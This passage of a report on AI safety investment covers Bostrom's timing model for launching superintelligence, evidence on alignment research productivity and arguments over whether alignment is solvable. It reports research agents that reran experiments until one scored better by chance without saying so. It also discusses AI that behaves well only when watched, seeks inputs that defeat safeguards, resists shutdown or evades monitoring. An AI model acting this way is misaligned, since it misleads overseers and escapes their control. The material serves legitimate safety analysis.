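| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

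A long wait makes sense only when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. Fast progress soon leaves little risk to remove, and if progress is very slow, more people die during each year of waiting than the added safety saves. The longest waits in Bostrom's basic model also require a very high starting risk. If that risk is 99 percent, waiting 58 years is justified even when research removes only 0.1 percent of the risk each year.

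Safety investment does not always make the launch safer. Raising the rate of progress from 1 to 2 percent a year does not change the decision, because waiting isn't worthwhile until the rate exceeds about 2.3 percent. Raising it from 5 to 10 percent lowers the risk at launch from 32 to 19 percent and slightly lengthens the wait. If a single discovery cuts today's risk from 50 to 40 percent but leaves the rate of progress at 5 percent, the planner still launches when the risk reaches 32 percent, but does so four years sooner, which saves the people who would have died in those years.

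### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom's figure for ordinary deaths looks too high for a short wait. A rate of 2.5 percent a year means 200 million deaths in the first year among 8 billion people. Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent. The figures differ because the model assumes a constant yearly risk, based on an average of 40 remaining years, whereas most people face a low risk now and a high one in old age.

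If the death rate stayed at 0.8 percent, the best wait in the main example would be 27 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch would be 12 percent. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so on Bostrom's other assumptions the best wait is between 9 and 27 years.

How people value the extra centuries matters too. If they discount the future at 3 percent a year, the distant part of a 1,400-year life is worth little to them and they have less reason to hurry. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, they have more. Bostrom then adds diminishing returns, so that an extra decade means less to someone who already expects centuries. Starting from a 50 percent risk, the best waits are:

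| Assumptions | Research removes 1% of risk a year | Research removes 10% of risk a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | None | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 29 years | 11.3 years |
| Also twice the quality of life | None | 6.7 years |
| Also diminishing returns | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

The answer is fairly stable when research makes steady progress, and close to arbitrary when it barely moves.

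The best time to launch also differs from person to person. In the basic model with 5 percent progress and a 50 percent risk, someone with ten years to live should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait about 15 years. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so a policy that prioritises the worst off would tend to favour a shorter wait.

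### A pause once AGI exists

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress when AGI first exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it in their work. In the multiphase version of his model, research removes 5 or 10 percent of the risk each year until AGI arrives. The annual rate then rises to 70 percent for about 3.6 months, falls to 25 percent for the next year, returns to 5 or 10 percent for five years, and finally drops to 2 percent.

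Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 50 percent, and safety progress ordinarily cuts it by 5 percent a year. The risk is down to 39 percent when AGI arrives, and the best plan is then to pause for 1.3 years, which lowers it to 20 percent. Many of Bostrom's recommended pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because the assumed rate of progress drops at those points. The recommendations therefore depend heavily on guesses about how long each burst of progress lasts.

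If the planner can also speed up the arrival of AGI, the best plan in this example is to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch comes 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. The risk is 26 percent instead of 20, but the plan avoids five more years of ordinary deaths.

That advice depends on how likely the pause is to happen. If a developer hurries to AGI but has to launch immediately because a rival is about to, it faces a 50 percent risk, compared with 39 percent for launching without a pause on the original schedule. Bostrom thinks the current leader is only a few months ahead. That might be enough time for the first burst of research, which would lower the hurried developer's risk to 35 percent, but not for the full 1.3 years.

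Gan finds that pausing at the start is best if safety research stays equally productive and its results remain useful for later models, because earlier research protects against more of the danger that arises as AI develops. In Bostrom's main model, AI does no harm until the launch, so postponing safety research exposes nobody to harm from AI before then. But Bostrom allows that AI short of AGI could make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading biological weapons, which would favour shorter pauses.

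Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so AI advances explosively once the pause ends. Bostrom is least worried about a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, since it ends when a competitor catches up. Government bans and international prohibitions could last longer but carry more of these dangers.

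### Waiting for test results

In a further version, the planner still knows the rate of safety progress but no longer knows the starting risk. It is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, with an average of 50 percent. Researchers test the system each time their work has removed another 20 percent of the risk, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

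Even one result can be informative when beliefs are so spread out. In a test at the starting values, a pass would lower the average estimate of the risk from 50 to 20 percent, and a failure would raise it to 80 percent. The best plan becomes a rule for responding to results instead of a date. In the example with AGI five years away, the expected pause is 1.1 years if the starting risk is 1 percent and 5.5 years if it is 99 percent.

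Compared with the best fixed pause, testing in this example lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another scenario, where AGI already exists, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15 to 17 percent. Both changes are improvements by Bostrom's measure, since the planner saves time when the test results are good. The benefit depends on developers acting on bad results and on the tests being reliable. A dangerous system that behaved well only when watched would pass too often.

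### Whose survival counts

Most critics attack the standpoint more than the mathematics. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objects that the model counts people's years of life but leaves out much of what they want, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that Bostrom's stated limits work as a "deniability clause" for a reckless conclusion. Häggström would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

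Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In reply to Kulveit, Bostrom calls the person-affecting standpoint one possible voice in a "moral parliament", where several ethical views share influence, and does not argue that it is the correct one. Bostrom adds that concern for children favours launching later, while concern for ageing parents favours launching earlier. Bostrom also thinks governments act as if they care more about current citizens than about everyone who might ever live. That may be true, but as another commenter replied, caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

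Even modest concern for future generations can make the best wait much longer. One commenter reran the basic model assuming people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 percent starting risk and 10 percent progress, the best wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. If they would give up half, the best wait was at least 28 years in every case.

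Binder's earlier *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which Bostrom cites, applies almost the same stopping rule to the survival of humanity. This standpoint changes the risk of waiting, which becomes the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease, wipes everyone out first. Binder tries a rate of 0.1 percent a year, one twenty-fifth of Bostrom's m₀. With a 50 percent starting risk and 5 percent progress a year, the best wait becomes about 64 years, and the risk at launch is 2 percent. Most of the disagreement over whether to wait 9 years or 64 is therefore about whose survival counts, and better estimates of AI risk would not settle it.

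Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected share of people who die. A commenter objected that the simplest model then makes it worthwhile to kill 97 percent of humanity for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find abhorrent. Bostrom replied that the 97 percent figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology develop. The commenter answered that the later models have the same problem at lower percentages, such as the 32 percent in the main example.

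The launch does come in the basic model, although the same commenter suspected that it never would because each year's population would calculate a fresh delay. The rule is to launch once the risk falls to 31.8 percent, and that threshold stays the same whenever people apply it, as long as they have 40 years left on average. After one year of waiting, the calculation gives 7.8 more years, not another 8.8.

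Other commenters questioned the assumed benefit. If only one person in ten received the longer life, the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch would fall from 97 to 77 percent. The model also leaves out outcomes that could be worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

People may also be able to live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom tests an extreme case in which ordinary mortality falls to the post-launch level as soon as AGI exists, without a full launch. In the example with AGI five years away, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. But as one commenter complained, Bostrom never estimates how likely such medical progress is. In the basic model, a much smaller advance that doubled people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years would lengthen the best wait from 9 to 19 years and lower the risk at launch from 32 to 18 percent.

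Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but noted that progress has been slow so far. He was more doubtful about cryonics, the preservation of bodies or brains at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later, because hardly anyone signs up for it. AI short of superintelligence might speed up medical research, which he counted as another reason to pause as late as possible.

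## What experience shows about effort and breakthroughs

Most models of safety investment depend on a guess about how much progress research effort produces. The evidence is indirect and comes from a large alignment programme that ended early, from mathematics, and from experiments in which AI does the research.

### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

OpenAI started its Superalignment team in July 2023 with a four-year deadline. The team planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher and then run it at very large scale. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the 20 percent of compute that OpenAI had pledged. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team after about ten months.

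The team's best-known result concerns "weak-to-strong" supervision, a stand-in for humans supervising an AI smarter than themselves. The researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, including the wrong ones. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed far better than the weaker model, at roughly the level of GPT-3.5. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The work did not solve the problem, but it gave later researchers a way to measure progress on it.

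Ten months without a solution is weak evidence that funding cannot produce one. Suppose the full programme, with all its compute, had an even chance of succeeding within four years. At a constant hazard rate, it would have only a 13 percent chance of succeeding in the first ten months. Someone who initially considered this assumption and the view that money achieves nothing equally likely should now lower the probability of the first from 50 to 46 percent. The shift should be even smaller if the team had only part of its compute. In addition, Leike left because he disagreed with the company's priorities, not because the research had reached a dead end.

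There is no comparison group either, since nobody ran a similar team with a smaller budget. The episode is better evidence that pledges can overstate investment. A model that measured safety investment by the announced 20 percent would have counted compute that the researchers never had.

### Four thousand mathematics problems

Mathematics offers a much larger sample. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and in October 2026 posted solutions or progress on 372 of them, or 9 percent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 complete solutions, or 6 percent of the problems attempted. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs, and 14 others needed repairs.

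The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro compute, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost about the same, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million in total, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per complete solution.

More effort produced more solutions. At the same success rate, a run on 400 such problems would have solved about 23. But someone who cared about one particular problem on the list had a 6 percent chance of seeing it solved. Alignment is more like that one problem than the whole list if a single unsolved part is enough to cause a catastrophe.

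A second run on the 3,766 problems without a complete solution would help show whether repeated attempts produce more solutions. If every problem has the same chance of being solved in each run, as in a memoryless breakthrough model, the second run would solve about 220 more. If each problem has a fixed difficulty and the model has already solved every problem it can, the second run would solve almost none. The published material is not enough to distinguish between these possibilities, because OpenAI released its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

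The success rate also depends heavily on how people choose the problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9 percent with a 45 percent rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. In the First Proof challenge, outside experts set ten research problems, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI thought at least five of its ten answers were probably correct. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* explains that people picked the best of a few attempts for some of those problems. When outsiders set the list, readers can at least see the failures. When OpenAI announced ten further results in August 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not disclosed how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

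The comparison with alignment is limited mainly because mathematicians can check a proof. About 42 percent of the October results come with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. A developer can therefore run a model thousands of times and keep only the proofs that pass. Marcus (2026) suggests in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the success might come from clever use of Lean and artificial training data, in which case it would not carry over to other fields. No comparable program can check whether an alignment method will work on a superintelligence, so a thousand attempts could yield many methods that only look right.

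### Waiting times before AI

Famous problems have often taken human mathematicians a long time. Fermat's Last Theorem took more than 350 years to prove, the four-colour theorem 124 and the Poincaré conjecture about a century. These examples are a biased sample, though, because people remember them partly for how long they took, and a list of solved problems leaves out unsolved ones.

A list drawn up in advance avoids some of this bias. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each. By the end of 2025, mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. That is one success in about 155 problem-years, counting each problem until its solution or the end of 2025, or a hazard rate of roughly 0.6 percent a year. This estimate is very uncertain, since a single success is compatible with any rate from about 0.02 to 3.6 percent. The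 institute also chose problems that many people had already failed to solve, so the sample leans towards very hard ones.

The prize for proving the Poincaré conjecture may not have sped up the proof at all. Grigori Perelman, who proved it, had started on the underlying mathematics before the prize existed, and he turned the money down. It is hard to tell from history whether effort brings solutions sooner, because researchers move to a problem when it starts to look solvable. Effort and success then rise together even if the extra people contribute little.

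*An apple picking model for AI R and D* uses the public log of the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. In October 2024, a new training method called Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a 21 percent improvement from one original idea. Other entries are shallower optimisations. Progress of this kind mixes gradual gains with occasional breakthroughs, so neither a purely gradual model nor a single-breakthrough model describes it well. However, a list of records omits most failed attempts, and training a small model faster is a much narrower goal than alignment.

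Past waiting times can also become useless when the kind of effort changes. The ten problems in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had seen no progress on their main results for at least a decade. The model solved them using a total of about $2,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. A forecaster extrapolating from that decade of human work would have expected a much longer wait. OpenAI reported only the successes, so these cases are no guide to the average problem, but they show that a hazard rate estimated from human research may not apply to AI research.

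### AI as the researcher

With AI agents, experimenters can set the budget in advance and record every attempt. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test, in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way of training an AI after its pretraining. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human invention, self-distillation policy optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced that method.

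GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after Epoch allowed for slower training and excluded out-of-scope parts. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and neither made this clear in its write-up. Part of the compute therefore went into making the results look better, and people then had to spend time checking which gains were real.

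Epoch also tested newer models whose training data probably included the human method, but they still fell short of the original result. The models therefore struggled not only to come up with ideas but also to carry out one that people had already shown to work.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a less structured task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data has changed. For each question, they gave a Claude Opus 4.8 agent six days, $3,000 in model credits and extra computing power to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the results.

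The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They asked other AI tools for criticism dozens of times, and those tools found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

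Both agents stopped with more than half their model credits unspent. A larger budget would probably not have helped, because they could not turn the money they already had into useful work. Most models of safety investment leave out this step, so in them a dollar always produces some amount of research.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. *ResearchGym* (2026) reports a similar result for an older agent based on GPT-5, which beat the existing methods in only one of 15 runs. That run surpassed the solution from a prominent conference paper, so even unreliable agents can occasionally produce something valuable if someone can afford many runs and recognize the good one. The failures may not last long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the relevant abilities are improving rapidly and warn that they are getting harder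 to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### AI doing alignment research

AI has done much better on alignment problems that researchers can score automatically. In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, returned to the problem that the Superalignment team had studied. Leike, now at Anthropic, was one of the five researchers. Their score is 0 if the stronger model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked for five days (800 hours in total) and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

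When nine agents each started with a different research direction, the team improved faster and finished with a higher score than nine agents without assigned directions. The undirected agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the model train on its own answers. This fits Wu's model, in which repeated work on one approach is a poor substitute for testing several.

The 0.97 was for very small models, and the success carried over only partly. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding tests, but another leading method failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods with Anthropic's production systems and a much larger model, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect their set-up was at fault. Still, a funder who had estimated research productivity from the small models would have been far too optimistic about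 that trial.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five Claude agents worked in parallel on each for up to 48 hours. Together the agents proposed 1,601 methods, and each method they tried had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems.

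On all seven problems, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so an hour of human work cost as much as about 37 hours of agent work. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods differed only by luck, the top one would score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Doubling the number of attempts would add only 0.2. Luck does not fully explain the agents' results, because the leading method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

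Here, giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference, and teams that explored a wider range of ideas did not score higher. This conflicts with the earlier finding about assigned directions. The difference may come from the problems studied, since variety probably matters less when a good approach already exists. The agents began with a survey of published remedies, and for sycophancy 98 percent of their methods used the same known approach.

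In a trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours testing more than 50 solutions to improve an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. It raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The score came from Petri, a tool in which one AI stages conversations to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the responses. Sonnet 5 was optimising for this score, so the model's behaviour outside Petri's tests may have improved less.

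These experiments come closest to measuring how much alignment progress a given amount of effort produces. For failures with a good test, progress takes little effort, and the amount needed is falling. We can't assume the same for the whole problem, because the most worrying failures may have no test yet. Clark reports in *Import AI 459* that the UK AI Security Institute also expects mistakes in automated alignment research to be harder to spot than mistakes in human work.

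### Which research will speed up first

Capability research gets clear feedback. Developers can see within hours whether a change makes training cheaper or raises a test score, and they earn money from the improvement. Chen and colleagues worry that serious alignment failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. In that case, each experiment would take much longer, and alignment would keep improving but more slowly than capability.

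The argument that agents will speed up safety research before capability research starts with the shortage of alignment researchers. Wen and colleagues say they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them, and agents can fill that gap cheaply. Capability research also depends more on hardware, and extra agents don't help much if they all have to wait for the same chips.

A simple calculation shows how either side could be right. It assumes that AI speeds up one part of the work but not the rest, and that progress requires both. The shares in the table are illustrative.

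| Type of research | Share that AI speeds up | Overall speed if that share goes 10 times as fast | If it goes 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times |
| Alignment | 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| Capability, mostly waiting for compute | 40% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |

In the first two rows, alignment falls behind, and faster agents widen the gap. In the last two, alignment has a small lead. In every row, overall speed soon depends mostly on the work that AI cannot speed up. Safety funders could therefore gain more by building good tests for alignment failures than by buying more agents. Raising the share of alignment work that AI can speed up from 50 to 80 percent would double the overall speed of that work, even with agents only ten times as fast.

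Some of the money for this work may come from competition. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that pressure to release new models gives companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. In Petri's audits, misbehaviour by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google fell substantially during 2025 even as the models became more capable, though Rinehart treats xAI as an exception. Rinehart draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought societies mostly discover what is safe by trying things and correcting mistakes. On this view, stopping development would also stop the learning that makes later AI safer.

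This is a reasonable objection to models in which every dollar a company spends on speed reduces safety. Customers dislike an assistant that lies or deletes their files, so a company that fixes those problems can sell more. But falling scores during a race do not show that the race caused the fall, since many researchers would have worked on alignment anyway. Rinehart also accepts that the trend may not continue as AI becomes more capable.

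Competition gives companies much less reason to prevent failures that no customer has experienced, such as a future AI escaping human control. OpenAI was competing hard in 2023 and 2024, and it kept improving the behaviour of the products it sold. But its Superalignment team, which worked on AI that did not exist yet, did not get the compute it had been promised.

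## Whether alignment can be solved at all

Some researchers argue that q, the probability that alignment can be solved, is zero, in which case no budget could produce a solution. Their conclusion depends largely on what they would accept as a solution.

### What counts as a solution

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), Carlsmith starts from the goals of avoiding a loss of control and gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligence. A loss of control means that AIs that seek power against their developers' and users' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet. Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. Carlsmith considers alignment solved if people achieve both goals, build superintelligent agents, and can safely use those agents' main abilities.

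People could also escape disaster without solving the problem. They "avoid" the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, and "handle" it if they build such agents but can use them safely only for limited tasks, such as mathematics. So a proof that alignment has no solution would not make catastrophe certain, but it would be a strong reason not to build such agents.

Under Carlsmith's definition, a solution need not work for the most powerful AI physically possible, last forever, or be something that even a reckless rival could adopt without disadvantage. The first safe superintelligence could help people with those harder problems, or warn them that it cannot. But the definition also allows a disaster soon after the problem is "solved", for instance because another developer's AI is already out of control. By contrast, in a model where the outcome depends on whether a solution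 or a catastrophe comes first, a solution ends the danger for everyone.

### Proofs about all possible programs

One argument that alignment cannot be solved comes from computer science. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Rice's theorem extends this to any question about what a program does that has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, including whether an AI is aligned.

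*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains why no verifier can correctly judge the alignment of every AI. If such a verifier existed, a programmer could write an AI that runs a copy of it on the AI's own code. The AI would then do something harmful if the verdict was "aligned" and behave perfectly if it was "misaligned", so the verifier would be wrong either way.

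The proof does not rule out correctly judging whether a particular AI is aligned. Melo and colleagues point out that engineers can start with components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. If a model is guaranteed to finish its calculation, engineers can also add a filter, which the paper calls a judge function, to check each output and replace any unacceptable one with a harmless default. Similarly, the designers of a chess program can guarantee that all its moves are legal, even though its opponent may be unable to predict them.

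*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will sometimes behave unpredictably. The chess example partly answers this argument too, since behaviour can be unpredictable and still stay within safe limits.

A guarantee of this kind is only as good as the judge function, and Melo and colleagues accept that defining one is the main difficulty. Nobody can write down rules for "harmless" as they can for chess. A filter that examines one output at a time could also miss harm that builds up over many outputs that each look harmless. Checking a model on every possible input is infeasible, because there are more possible 34-character inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

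The undecidability proof should therefore lower a funder's confidence in training an AI by any means available and then looking for a general test to certify it. In Wu's terms, the proof is evidence that this approach is invalid, but much weaker evidence that the whole problem is invalid.

### Are safe policies vanishingly rare?

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims to have found five separate proofs that alignment through machine learning is impossible. One of them counts policies, a policy being a rule that turns inputs into outputs. If the input is m yes-or-no facts and the output is a single yes or no, there are 2^(2^m) possible policies. If only one of them is safe, the safe share is

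2^(−2^m).

The share is one in 65,536 with four facts, one in 4.3 billion with five, and about one in 10^308 with ten. Yao takes the number of facts, m, as a measure of capability and concludes that safe policies become vanishingly rare as AI becomes more capable.

The argument depends on the assumption that exactly one policy is safe. Ten facts give 1,024 possible inputs. Suppose the wrong answer is dangerous for only 20 of them, and either answer is acceptable for the rest. The share of policies that is safe is then 2^(−20), or about one in a million, and it stays the same as m grows unless the number of dangerous inputs grows too.

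Rarity is also a poor guide to how hard a policy is to build. Only one of the 2^1,024 policies for ten-digit binary numbers correctly identifies every even number, yet a beginner can program it in one line. The single safe policy in Yao's example answers 0 to everything, which makes it about the easiest policy to build. Developers don't pick policies at random, so their chance of finding a safe one depends on whether their methods lead towards it.

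Another of Yao's theorems states that the safe settings of a neural network's parameters take up zero volume among all possible settings, so training will almost surely miss them. In the proof, each network has a safety margin that changes smoothly with its parameters, and the network counts as safe if the margin is at least ε. Yao argues that an arbitrarily small change can always push the margin below ε, but this is true only if the margin is exactly ε. If a network has a margin of 2ε, all networks with sufficiently similar parameters also have margins above ε, and together they take up some volume. Yao's own simulation also suggests that safe settings take up some volume, since 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372 percent) had a hazard probability below 1 percent.

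Yao's result about checking is sounder. Deciding whether a policy's error rate is zero is coNP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But this applies only if the tolerable error rate is below 2^(−m). Above that, random testing can work. After 3,000 random tests without a failure, a developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Showing a rate below one in a billion, which Yao expects society to demand, would take 3 billion tests.

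Yao replies that good average performance gives little assurance when a capable AI may search for the rare inputs on which its safeguards fail. This is a serious objection to random testing, which assumes that an AI meets the same situations in use as in tests and behaves the same way in both. But it applies mainly to an AI that already works against its developers, so it does not show that they could never have built a cooperative one.

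Yao also argues that training for capability generally makes AI less safe. Misbehaviour fell during 2025 as models became more capable, which is evidence against this as a general rule. However, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment is not improving fast enough to match the higher stakes.

Yao calls alignment a logical contradiction but leaves developers three options: limit AI's capabilities, accept a risk they cannot rule out, or find methods that make AI safe by construction. Accepting a small enough risk would count as solving alignment in the looser sense, and the third option is close to what Melo and colleagues recommend.

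### A moving target, rare failures and groups of AIs

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes a broader case that doesn't depend on any one theorem. It begins with the difficulty of deciding what to align AI to. People disagree about values, hold values that conflict, and change their values over time. AI may itself change the values people later use to judge it. People could use a fair process to choose the principles, but they would then have to decide what makes a process fair.

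This objection is strong against aligning AI with "human values" as a whole, but weaker against the narrower goal of keeping AI under human control. People who disagree about almost everything else can agree that an AI should not copy itself to hidden servers or resist being switched off. Carlsmith expects typical loss-of-control scenarios to be flagrant, involving violence, coercion or obvious manipulation. Großmann doubts that people can identify catastrophic risks in advance, since small changes in a complex society can combine in ways nobody foresees.

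Großmann next argues that even with a clear target, nobody can guarantee that an AI will meet it in every situation it encounters. Verification has the limits described above, monitors miss things, and training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and others, would combine a world model, a safety specification and a program that checks one against the other. Großmann answers that such a guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate enough, but concedes that narrow, well-specified problems are solvable and that the computational results describe worst cases.

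People accept some risk of a crash when they fly, and they could accept a tolerable risk from AI without a guarantee of safety, but Großmann objects that rare failures add up. If people use an AI a billion times a day and one use in 10 trillion leads to catastrophe, the hazard rate is 3.7 percent a year and the chance of catastrophe within 20 years is 52 percent. Keeping the risk to 1 percent over a century would require a failure rate of about one in 3.7 quadrillion uses.

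These numbers make the tolerable standard look very demanding, but they are based on treating each use as an independent chance of disaster. A failure would usually have to get past monitoring, security and human intervention before it became irreversible. If those safeguards stop 999 failures in 1,000, the AI can fail a thousand times as often for the same overall risk. This calculation doesn't hold if one failure can disable the safeguards or spread to many copies of the AI, and Großmann warns that failures could spread this way.

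Finally, Großmann argues that even if each AI is aligned, society may not be safe. In an experiment by Shen and colleagues, groups of AI agents trained to follow Anthropic's written principles achieved business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethics. Feedback loops can also arise when no part of a system is misaligned. A study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues found that sending more police to an area leads them to record more crime there, which causes the software to send still more.

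Großmann admits that none of the experiments with groups of agents began with perfectly aligned ones, so they can't show what perfect alignment would achieve. They do show that safety training for individual models doesn't automatically carry over to groups. Großmann concludes that governments and companies should spend now on making institutions more resilient, rather than wait for a solution that may never come.

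### How these arguments change a model

A convincing proof that alignment has no solution in the strict sense would reduce q to zero in a model that requires zero risk, but would leave q unchanged in a model that allows a tolerable risk. An estimate such as "q is 70 percent" therefore means little unless its author says how much risk may remain.

The argument from rare failures does not change q, but it sets a minimum for the hazard rate. Suppose the hazard of catastrophe is 2 percent a year today and safety research halves it every five years. The total risk over all future years is then 13 percent. If research can never bring the hazard below 0.2 percent a year and halves only the part above that minimum, the risk is 28 percent over a century and 68 percent over five centuries.

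A floor also reduces the benefit of investment. Doubling the speed of research lowers the risk over a century from 13 to 7 percent without the floor, but only from 28 to 23 percent with it. Once the hazard is close to the floor, a funder can do more by lowering the floor than by speeding up research, for example by limiting how widely people use the most dangerous AI.

Großmann's arguments about changing values and societies go further, implying that there is no permanent solution. A solution might work for a while and then fail when AI or its surroundings change. Suppose researchers need five years on average to find a solution, each solution lasts ten years on average, and the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent a year whenever there is no working solution. If the first solution lasted forever, the total risk would be 9 percent. With temporary solutions, it is 31 percent over 50 years and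 73 percent over two centuries. Finding solutions twice as fast lowers the 50-year risk to 20 percent, but researchers still have to keep replacing the ones that fail.

### Cooperative and uncooperative AI work

The research group EleutherAI published a detailed model of this kind in 2026. It covers the AI labour used to build the next generation of AI. Some of this labour is cooperative, meaning it helps people oversee and correct later AI, and some is uncooperative, meaning it makes later AI harder to oversee. Each kind tends to produce more of itself, so the model tracks u, the uncooperative share of the labour.

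Cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative AI by accident, through oversights or poor understanding. EleutherAI calls this leakage and estimates it at 6.2 percent. Nothing leaks the other way, because carelessness rarely makes an AI more cooperative. Detect-and-fix coverage, f, is the share of current misbehaviour that developers have both noticed and corrected. Once AI does nearly all the work, new uncooperative work is

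U = (1 − f) × [k(1 − u) + u],

where k is leakage. The first term in the square brackets is what leaks from cooperative work, and the second is uncooperative work reproducing itself. The share u then moves towards U/F, where F is all the new work that developers keep.

Coverage, the share of misbehaviour that developers have noticed and fixed, rises as people and cooperative AI build monitoring tools and falls as uncooperative AI develops ways to evade them. New systems also bring new kinds of failure that existing tools miss, even if no AI is hiding anything. EleutherAI assumes that developers currently notice half of all misbehaviour. Developers have fixed about 56 percent of what they notice, so coverage is 28 percent.

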